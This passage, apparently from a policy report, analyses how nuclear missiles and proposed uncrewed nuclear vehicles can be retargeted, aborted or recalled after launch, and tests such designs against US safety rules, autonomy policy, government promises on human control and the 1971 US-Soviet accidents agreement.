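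From 1973 the Air Force installed the Command Data Buffer, which let launch crews send new target data to the missiles through buried cables and cut retargeting to 30 or 40 minutes. In the mid-1990s new consoles, known as REACT, cut it to a few minutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. One purpose was to aim at Russian missiles that moved on trucks and trains, as *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman website, explains.

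The slow method had been a safeguard of sorts, because anyone who wanted to change a target secretly had to get into the silo. When remote retargeting removed that obstacle, the Air Force added other safeguards. It encrypted the data on the cables and had a second launch centre continually check the target data as the first one sent it. Any mismatch stops the change, and the crews have to find out why.

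The second centre protects against sabotage or a slip at the first. It would probably not catch a mistake by headquarters, because both centres would be working from the same wrong instructions. The Air Force tries to prevent such errors earlier by applying the rules for nuclear safety and certification to the targeting software, under Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSCI 13-5206*. Planners also have plenty of time in peacetime. When maintenance will take a missile out of service and another must cover its target, they usually request the change about 45 days ahead, according to Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*.

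### Aiming at the ocean

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would direct their forces to detarget strategic missiles by 30 May. They added in the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) that their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Britain and Russia reached a similar agreement that February, and China and Russia made a joint pledge later in the year.

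According to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting*, the United States carried out the agreement by removing the target data from some missiles and aiming others at open ocean. It removed the data from its Trident submarine missiles and from Peacekeeper, a land-based missile since retired. The older Minuteman III computer needs a constant reference for its alignment and cannot be left blank, so the Air Force set those missiles to come down in the sea if launched by accident.

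The crew can undo the ocean setting in seconds or minutes, which a critic quoted by Borja compared to changing television channels. The setting offers some protection against a technical accident, which is a real danger, and has almost no drawbacks, so the critic's description of the policy as "little more than public relations" is too harsh in that respect. But the agreement gives no protection against mistaken use, because a crew that receives a launch order selects a wartime target as part of carrying it out. A crew launching without authority could try to do the same, although it would still need the launch codes.

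The agreement may not protect against accidental launches of Russian missiles, the one case it was meant to cover. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, wrote that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, such as a silo in Montana or a command centre in London. Russia has not publicly confirmed this, and it has replaced many of its missiles since 1997. Other countries cannot check, which was one of the main criticisms of the agreement.

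Removing warheads from missiles would be a stronger measure than detargeting. Blair and colleagues estimated that putting the warheads back would take weeks, and satellites and inspectors could check that they were gone. In Paris on 27 May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop aiming missiles at those countries (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, 1997).

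### Retargeting in flight: the Tomahawk

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that US warships and submarines fire at targets on land. Block IV, a conventional version that entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. Controllers can switch it to any of 15 targets stored before launch or send it to any other GPS coordinates, according to *Tomahawk* (2025), published by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. The missile can circle while it waits for instructions and send back pictures from its camera. The newer Block V can also receive a new target in flight.

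In a 2015 test the destroyer USS Gridley launched a Tomahawk off California. The missile photographed damage on the ground, sent the picture to headquarters and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on a Navy range (Tomkins 2015, *Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities*). Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* adds that the tests were meant to show that controllers at several headquarters could redirect several missiles at once. The manufacturer announced the results, and nobody is reported to have tried to jam the link.

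Radio retargeting of cruise missiles is therefore an established technology, and it shows that a human can stay involved for most of a vehicle's flight without being aboard. A ballistic missile could not use such a link in the same way because it coasts for most of its flight.

### Whether any nuclear missile has such a link

No government has publicly confirmed that a nuclear missile can receive a new target in flight. The nuclear Tomahawk dated from the 1980s, long before Block IV, and the US Navy has since retired it.

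The most likely exception is Russia's Kh-102, which CSIS's *Kh-101 / Kh-102* (2017) describes as the nuclear version of the Kh-101 cruise missile. www1.ru's *X-101 поражает цель даже при перехвате* (2024) lists changing targets in flight as a feature of the conventional Kh-101. The National Interest's *Russia's Tu-95 Bomber Now Has Cruise Missiles That Can "Retarget"* reported only indications that the missile had this ability or would get it. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot quoted in CSBA's *One of Russia’s Most Deadly Bombers Now Has a Scary New Capability*, was sure that Russia would develop it, which implies that he thought it had not yet done so. Even if the Kh-101 has a radio link for retargeting, Russia may have left it out of the nuclear version.

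The War Zone's *Flight Testing Of Air Force's New Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missile Well Underway* says there is a real possibility that the American AGM-181 can communicate with the aircraft that launches it, because some conventional missiles already can. This is an inference that the Air Force has not confirmed.

Governments have not explained why they leave the link out, but several reasons are likely. Nuclear planners mostly aim at fixed places, so a missile rarely needs a new target in the last few hours. A bomber crew can also be given a new target before it releases the missile. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink*, a former B-52 pilot listed this and recall among the bomber's advantages over other nuclear forces. A missile that transmits may give away its position, and the satellites it depends on may not survive the start of a nuclear war.

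The strongest reason is probably the risk that someone else will use the link. According to Defense Update, the Tomahawk's network connection was recognized as a possible weakness, and its shipboard control system was tested with simulated cyber attacks. A navy can accept some remaining risk with a conventional missile carrying a warhead of about 450 kg, but the same risk is much harder to accept with a warhead that could destroy a city.

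### Steering a missile to an empty place

Frankel, whose destruct codes for ballistic missiles were described earlier, proposed a different way to abort cruise missiles. A coded message would tell the missile's computer to disarm the warhead and change course for somewhere uninhabited, such as an ocean or the North Pole. The missile would also climb to a height where others could see it more easily, and could announce its change of course with a transmitter. He thought this would reduce the missile's range only slightly.

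If the disarming mechanism fails on a diverted cruise missile, the warhead may still explode, but far from people. Diversion also makes it easier to prove to the target country that the attack has been called off, a problem Frankel faced with ballistic missiles, because the country can see the missile climb and turn away as its owner promised. If the country still doesn't believe the owner, its fighters have a better chance of shooting the missile down once it climbs, which would also end the attack.

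The owner would have to know that the missile had been launched, but a cruise missile gives off too little heat for early-warning satellites to detect. Frankel suggested a small transmitter that would report the launch via satellite after a delay, to avoid revealing where the missile came from.

Diversion also depends on fuel. A missile with a range of 2,400 km, launched at maximum range against a target 1,000 km inland, would cross the coast after 1,400 km. If it turned round 500 km inland, it would have just enough fuel to get back to the sea. At 800 km/h, it would reach that point about 37 minutes before the target. After that, the owner could still disarm or crash it, but could not ditch it in the sea. An uncrewed aircraft with enough fuel to return home would not have this limit.

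### A false abort and a false new target

An enemy, a disloyal officer or a software fault might produce an unauthorized message that the vehicle accepts. The table compares a false abort with a false change of target.

| State of the weapon | False abort | False change of target |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in its silo | Cannot be used until technicians repair it, if the abort works before launch | No immediate effect, but a later launch hits the wrong place |
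| Uncrewed aircraft waiting for a go code | Goes home or destroys itself | Flies towards the wrong place, but cannot attack while its warhead stays locked |
| Cruise missile on its way to an approved target | The target survives | Somewhere else is destroyed |
| Cruise missile already diverted to the ocean | No further effect | Could attack after all, if its warhead can still arm |

A false abort deprives the owner of a weapon, and many at once could make it lose a war, as General Power feared. But a false abort cannot start an attack. The worst outcome for people on the ground is a crash that scatters plutonium.

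Hackers who send a false change of target to a weapon already launched by its owner can turn an authorized strike into an unauthorized one. The missile might hit a city that the president had chosen to spare, or a country that was not in the war. That country would see a nuclear attack and might dismiss any explanation about a forged message as an excuse.

The harm a forged message could do depends on what the message can contain. If it can only select from a list of stored targets, as with the Tomahawk's 15, a forger can hit only targets that planners have already approved, although hitting the wrong one could still widen a war. If it can contain any coordinates, a forger can hit anything within range. An honest officer could also hit the wrong place by mistyping the coordinates, since an error of one degree of latitude moves the aim point by 111 km. Checking that the message is genuine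 would not catch this error.

### Who should send each message, and over what link

Frankel proposed that only people who can order a launch should be able to abort one. The case for restricting retargeting is stronger, because a new target is in effect a new decision to attack. In the United States, only the president would be able to order a new target, and the message would need at least the same checks as a go code, which a bomber crew authenticates before acting on it. A government that delegates launch authority in a crisis could still keep retargeting authority at the top. Frankel suggested keeping control of the code that switches off the abort in the same way.

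A government could reasonably let more people send an abort, such as the senior duty officers who would be the first to learn of a false alarm. Failing to abort a mistaken strike is irreversible, while a wrong abort can often be corrected by launching another weapon. But officers could then veto a president's valid order, which some presidents would refuse to allow and voters might also oppose.

Requiring several people to agree makes it harder to forge a message but also harder to send a genuine one. Frankel's split codes could ease this problem, because some of the parts could be enough to reconstruct the whole code. Suppose five centres hold one part each. Each centre has a 90 per cent chance of being in contact when leaders need it and a 1 per cent chance of having lost its part to a spy, independently of the others.

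| Parts needed | Chance that a genuine message can be sent | Chance that a spy has enough parts |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five, for an abort | 99.95 per cent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four of five, for a new target | 92 per cent | About 1 in 20 million |

These numbers are invented, and they would not hold if one spy had access to all five centres. But they show why the two messages should have different thresholds. If a genuine abort fails to get through, a city may be destroyed by mistake. Losing a genuine change of target is less serious, because the missile continues to a target that someone with authority had approved, and the government can still abort it.

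Using one receiver for both messages saves weight and leaves fewer parts to fail, but one fault can then disable the abort, and one software flaw can expose the targeting. Something similar happened on the ground on 23 October 2010, when crews at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for a little under an hour. Borja cites an analysis that blamed one badly seated circuit card for jamming the network that carried all the centres' traffic. During the outage, the crews could not send the inhibit commands that stop the missiles from responding to the airborne launch centre. Investigators of a similar fault in 1998 had recommended changes, some of which the Air Force never made.

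The simplest solution is to leave out in-flight retargeting and keep the abort. Frankel's destruct code has only one meaning and cannot carry coordinates. Before launch, planners could store the target and one empty area of sea in the missile's memory, and the abort code would switch the missile to the empty area. A forger with the code could only send the missile there. Someone might tamper with the stored area before launch, but a second launch centre could check it, as one does now with Minuteman targets.

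Some commanders would want more than that. Gunzinger valued the ability to respond to targets that appear unexpectedly, such as mobile missile launchers. A president might also want to move a strike from a city to a remote base without cancelling it. If a government insisted on retargeting in flight, it could use a separate receiver and codes, and limit the choice to approved targets. It could also have the warhead lock again after every change of target until the president's command centre sent a new unlocking code. Losing the radio link should never change a recoverable aircraft's target.

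### How much the vehicle chooses for itself

A vehicle may also change its target without any message if its designers let it choose. The design determines how much human judgement this removes.

**Flying a fixed route.** A pre-programmed vehicle such as the AGM-86B leaves the choice of target entirely to people, who make it before launch.

**Choosing among approved targets.** People approve a list, and the vehicle picks from it according to conditions such as weather, fuel or air defences. A human crew made this kind of choice on 9 August 1945, when the B-29 *Bockscar* was sent to bomb Kokura. The crew found the city obscured and tried again under fire. Running low on fuel, they flew 95 miles to Nagasaki and bombed it instead. Rebecca Grant cites the episode in an opinion article for Fox News to argue that pilots of the future B-21 may want AI's help with such decisions.

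A simple program could have followed the same rule, and engineers could have tested it thoroughly. But the decision determined which city's people would die. The crew could also have taken the bomb home or dropped it in the sea, and software would have those options only if its designers had included them. Leaders who approve a list must also accept the destruction of every place on it, in any order, because they will not know beforehand which one the vehicle will attack.

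**Identifying targets by machine learning.** The vehicle searches an area and compares what its sensors detect with patterns learned from examples. People approve a type of target, such as mobile missile launchers, but not a particular place. The machine decides that an object is a launcher and, by implication, that whatever surrounds it may be destroyed. Grant imagines AI helping pilots to find launchers, and thinks airmen might one day trust an uncrewed aircraft with a nuclear bomb. She still expects a human to decide whether to load the bomb and launch the aircraft, but that decision would come before the machine had found a target.

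Public evidence on how well machines recognize military targets is limited, and most of it concerns conventional weapons. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a missile from one viewing angle. Given pictures from a different sensor at a steeper angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence rating was 90 per cent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Pentagon's Maven system, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

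Image recognition has improved since then, so better results may be possible in 2026. The warning about unfamiliar conditions will probably remain valid for longer, because an enemy will hide its launchers, change their appearance and build decoys, and nobody can collect examples of how launchers would look during a nuclear war. No government has published tests of machine target recognition on a nuclear weapon.

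Even a very accurate system would make many errors if real targets were rare. Suppose it classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, and an area contains 10 missile launchers among 1,000 vehicles. It would find about 10 launchers but also mistake about 10 of the other 990 vehicles for launchers, so about half of its identified launchers would be other vehicles. Missile launches are similarly rare among the infrared events that early-warning satellites detect. According to the satellites' ground controllers, as cited by Borja, only about 200 of the 8,000 events detected each year are launches. People on the ground sort through the rest.

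An uncrewed aircraft could send back a picture and wait for a person's approval, much as the Tomahawk did in 2015. This would restore the human decision, but the aircraft would have to transmit near the enemy's defences. The reply would amount to an order to attack a new target, so it would need the same protection against forgery as any other change of target. If no reply came, the aircraft would have to leave the object alone.

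## Checking a design against safety rules and government promises

Anyone judging a proposed uncrewed nuclear vehicle can compare it with existing rules and promises. The US military has detailed safety rules for its nuclear weapons. Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and a 1971 agreement commits the United States and Russia to act if one of their weapons goes astray. Officials wrote most of these texts with the launch in mind, so what they require after launch depends on a few phrases and definitions.

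### The four surety standards

The US Defense Department uses "surety" to mean the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together. Its four surety standards stood in Directive 3150.02 until 17 December 2024, when an Instruction with the same number replaced it, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The Instruction calls for measures to:

- stop a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion after an accident, or after a crew has jettisoned it;
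- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon unless "competent authority" has ordered it;
- prevent the same things from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
- prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

Department of Defense official Deborah Rosenblum said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new version adds digital threats to the fourth standard, which used to require only adequate security. The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services rewrite their own rules, and the older rules apply until then.

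None of the standards requires a way to stop a weapon after a valid launch. The Instruction defines launching as propelling a nuclear-armed missile into flight beyond the launch site, and releasing as separating a missile or bomb from an aircraft. A crew that does either on a genuine order has met the standards, even if the president gave the order because of a false alarm. The standards therefore protect against accidents and unauthorized use but not against mistaken use. Even that protection is incomplete, because the Instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event.

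Under the definitions, an uncrewed bomber faces stricter rules than a missile. Taking off does not count as launching or releasing a weapon, so all four standards would apply until the aircraft dropped its bombs, perhaps ten hours after takeoff. The Instruction also requires measures to keep or restore physical control of the weapons. It does not explicitly require a person to be within reach of them, but Depp and Scharre believe the requirement cannot be met otherwise. The officials who certify the aircraft would have to decide whether that is correct.

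### How the Air Force applies the standards

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) turns the standards into engineering requirements. The chance of an accidental programmed launch must be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime, though the Fletcher committee distrusted such tiny probabilities in 1961. The design must also prevent any two independent human errors or unauthorized acts from arming, launching or releasing a weapon before anyone starts an authorized nuclear action.

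A weapon's lock must allow relocking "as long as the weapon has not been released or launched". That requirement ends when a missile leaves its silo or aircraft, but it would last for almost the whole flight of an uncrewed bomber. The president's command centre would therefore need to be able to relock the bombs by radio after sending the go code.

One requirement does apply after launch. Before a guided missile detonates, its computer must confirm that the missile will hit an authorized target. If it can't, the warhead must not produce a nuclear explosion. This automatic abort protects people elsewhere if the missile goes off course, but it doesn't protect people at the authorized target if the launch order was a mistake.

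The rules on human consent would be awkward for an uncrewed bomber. Pre-arming readies a weapon so that its release starts the sequence leading to detonation. Both pre-arming and release require a signal showing "unambiguous human intent". On newer weapons, the equipment that sends the pre-arming signal must not have access to the information needed to produce it until that information is needed. This seems to rule out storing the signal in the aircraft's memory. If the bomber returns by default, the information could arrive with the go code. If it proceeds by default, people would have to pre-arm its weapons before take-off.

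A companion manual, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), comes closest to addressing a change of mind. It describes a "Safing Command" that prevents a weapon's launch or release, or disables its ability to detonate. The system should send the command when people withdraw their intent to use the weapon, or when it detects a fault that could affect the critical signals. Losing the radio link would arguably be such a fault on an uncrewed bomber, which would then have to make its weapons safe. A missile without a receiver cannot get the command in flight, and the manual does not require missiles to have a receiver. The Air Force amended the manual again in June 2024, according to the notes to Costlow's article.

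The software manual also makes it hard to give a machine-learning program a critical task. Independent checkers have to examine the source code, which should be easy to understand and audit. Lin points out that a machine-learning system's knowledge is a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn into rules they understand. A simple program that turns the aircraft round at a set point would be much easier to certify.

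### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012, updated it in January 2023 and was still using it in early 2026. The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lin finds this phrase more reassuring than a promise of a human in the loop, because it draws attention to what the humans are supposed to do.

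The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A torpedo sent to a port a person chose falls outside this definition, even if it travels for days without contact. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions. A torpedo that arrives on schedule meets this requirement, even if the commander changed his mind a day earlier but could not contact it.

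The 2012 version of the directive prohibited uncrewed craft that lost their link from attacking targets that no authorized person had selected, but allowed them to continue to a target that someone had selected. The directive therefore addresses who chooses the target, discussed above, but not whether anyone can call off the attack.

### "Initiate and terminate"

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". "Terminate" could be read to mean that a president must be able to stop weapons already on their way. American doctrine gives this reading some support because, according to Shanahan, it counts the termination, destruction and disablement of nuclear weapons among the functions of nuclear command, alongside carrying out an attack.

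But the government made the promise while most of its deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles, and it announced no plan to make those missiles stoppable. It must have meant something narrower, probably that a human decides when to stop launching. The word "executing", also in the promise, raises the same difficulty. Depp and Scharre ask whether the promise covers actions down the chain of command after the president has decided. If it covered the flight to the target, every Minuteman launch would break it.

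The review states one administration's policy, and a later president can change it without asking Congress. There has been some continuity under President Trump. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command told a Senate subcommittee that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority. In the defense authorization act that President Biden signed in December 2024, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Turning a launch key is a positive human action, so a vehicle that cannot be recalled after launch also satisfies the statute.

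These commitments have not settled the limits on AI even for launch. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), still listed clear limits on AI in launch-related functions as a step the government could take.

### What other governments have promised

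Britain, France and the United States told a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This wording resembles the American promise but leaves out "terminate". Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI either, and that the United States included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI and then removed it. The final declaration, which more than 40 countries had endorsed by November 2023, does not mention nuclear weapons.

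Britain's own promise, also from 2022, sounds stronger. The government promised that, whatever use it makes of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Taken literally, this would include the flight of a Trident missile, which no prime minister could call back. The government presumably meant control until launch.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding, and it covers only the decision. On Xi's order, China could send out an uncrewed nuclear craft with no receiver, so it could not be recalled, without violating the statement.

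Lin's 2025 account of such commitments names the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, whose practice is less reassuring. Depp and Scharre describe Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If its sensors indicate a nuclear attack and no signal comes from headquarters within a set time, it passes the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer on duty. Russian officials said in 2011 that it was ready for combat and in 2018 that they had improved it. A human still launches the weapons, so Russia could sign the Biden-Xi sentence without giving up Perimeter or Poseidon.

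In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and communications, urging nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control. The resolution is a recommendation, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Like the governments' own promises, it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and the systems that support that decision, not whether a vehicle can be recalled.

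### The 1971 accidents agreement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the only international text that deals directly with a weapon already on its way. Article 2 requires each country to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must immediately "make every effort to take necessary measures to render harmless or destroy such weapon". The agreement has no expiry date, and neither the United States nor Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's obligations, is known to have withdrawn.

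Frankel thought the article remarkable because neither country could do this to a missile in flight without a destruct system, and the United States had deployed none. He thought the duty implied having the means to carry it out. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that the agreement made it an international obligation to take "every feasible effort" to prevent nuclear war by accident, which gives Frankel's reading some support. Destruct charges were feasible in 1971, since test missiles already carried them. A government that knew this and left them off its operational missiles could hardly claim, after an accident, to have made every effort.

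The wording weighs against his argument, however. The duty in Article 2 begins "in the event of such an accident", which suggests using whatever means exist at that moment. Article 1, which covers preparations, requires each country to maintain and improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary", so each government can decide that it does not need an abort.

Neither government seems to have read the agreement as Frankel did. The US arms control agency left the requirement out of its summary of the treaty, and Frankel found that many American negotiators did not remember it or paid it little attention. He saw no evidence that later meetings had changed the wording. Neither country is known to have accused the other of breaking the agreement by building missiles it could not destroy after launch. Frankel's reading is a good argument for being able to abort a missile, but it is weak evidence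 of what the two countries accepted.

Even on his reading, the agreement would not clearly cover mistaken use, such as a launch that a president orders on a false warning. That launch is neither accidental nor unauthorized, and the president can explain it. A government that discovered the mistake would have strong reason to act as Article 2 describes, but the text does not clearly require it to.

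### Two designs compared

Suppose the United States proposed two uncrewed nuclear vehicles, a bomber and a torpedo, with targets chosen by people. The bomber would fly to a turn-back point and return unless it received the go code. Its bombs would stay locked until the code arrived, and it could be recalled until it released them. The torpedo would have Poseidon's reported range and speed but no receiver. A submarine would launch it on the president's order, and it would reach a port 57 hours later.

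| Text | Uncrewed bomber that returns by default | Torpedo with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Surety standards | Apply in full until the bombs leave the aircraft | Apply in full until launch; afterwards, mainly a duty to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident |
| Air Force design rules, if applied to both | People must be able to relock the bombs in flight | No relocking after launch, but it must not explode if it cannot confirm its position |
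| Directive 3000.09 | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Humans can start and stop the attack | Humans start the attack, but nobody can stop it for 57 hours |
| US-British-French and Biden-Xi statements | Kept | Kept |
| 1971 agreement, after an accidental launch | The owner can recall it | The owner can only warn the target country |

The torpedo complies with every promise about the launch decision, but even if a human had studied the evidence for a week and given the order in person, it would be beyond anyone's control for more than two days after launch. Its biggest difficulty with the safety rules would be navigation, because satellite signals do not reach a craft running deep and its position errors would grow over the voyage. A designer could correct them by having it surface briefly near the target, without giving anyone a way to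 stop it.

The uncrewed bomber is far easier to stop than the torpedo but harder to certify, because its weapons would remain under the full safety rules while it flew, refuelled, circled and landed. This extra difficulty is partly justified, since the bomber could crash or fall into the wrong hands every time it was launched on a false alarm, while a torpedo that stayed in its submarine could not. But officials who judged the two designs only by these rules might reject the bomber and approve the torpedo, although the bomber gives much better protection against mistaken use.

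### Proposals for a new rule

The main proposals would not close this gap. The ban that Depp and Scharre want would prohibit the recoverable bomber but not the torpedo. They compare it to the US decision to renounce anti-satellite weapons that create debris. A bipartisan House bill introduced in April 2023 would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". It did not become law before that Congress ended, and it too concerned the launch.

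Depp and Scharre note that a later administration could overturn a Pentagon policy without Congress, but not a statute. They cite a 1980s law that required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. A similar law could require that humans be able to stop any new long-range uncrewed nuclear vehicle until shortly before it reaches its target. Congress would have to exempt ballistic missiles or require them to carry the kind of postlaunch destruct system that Frankel proposed.

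Lin argues that no agreement limiting AI in nuclear forces could be verified, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and a government could easily disguise that code. He contrasts this with traditional arms control, in which satellites could watch missile tests and the building of submarines and silos. A ban on a whole class of vehicle, such as nuclear-armed torpedoes that cross oceans, would be closer to traditional arms control. Poseidon, one such torpedo, needs a specially adapted submarine, so it would be hard to deploy in secret.

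Lin's objection would also apply to a rule allowing such vehicles only if they return by default. Russia could show American inspectors a vehicle turning round when it lost radio contact, then load different software the next day. The two governments would also have to start almost from nothing, since New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.
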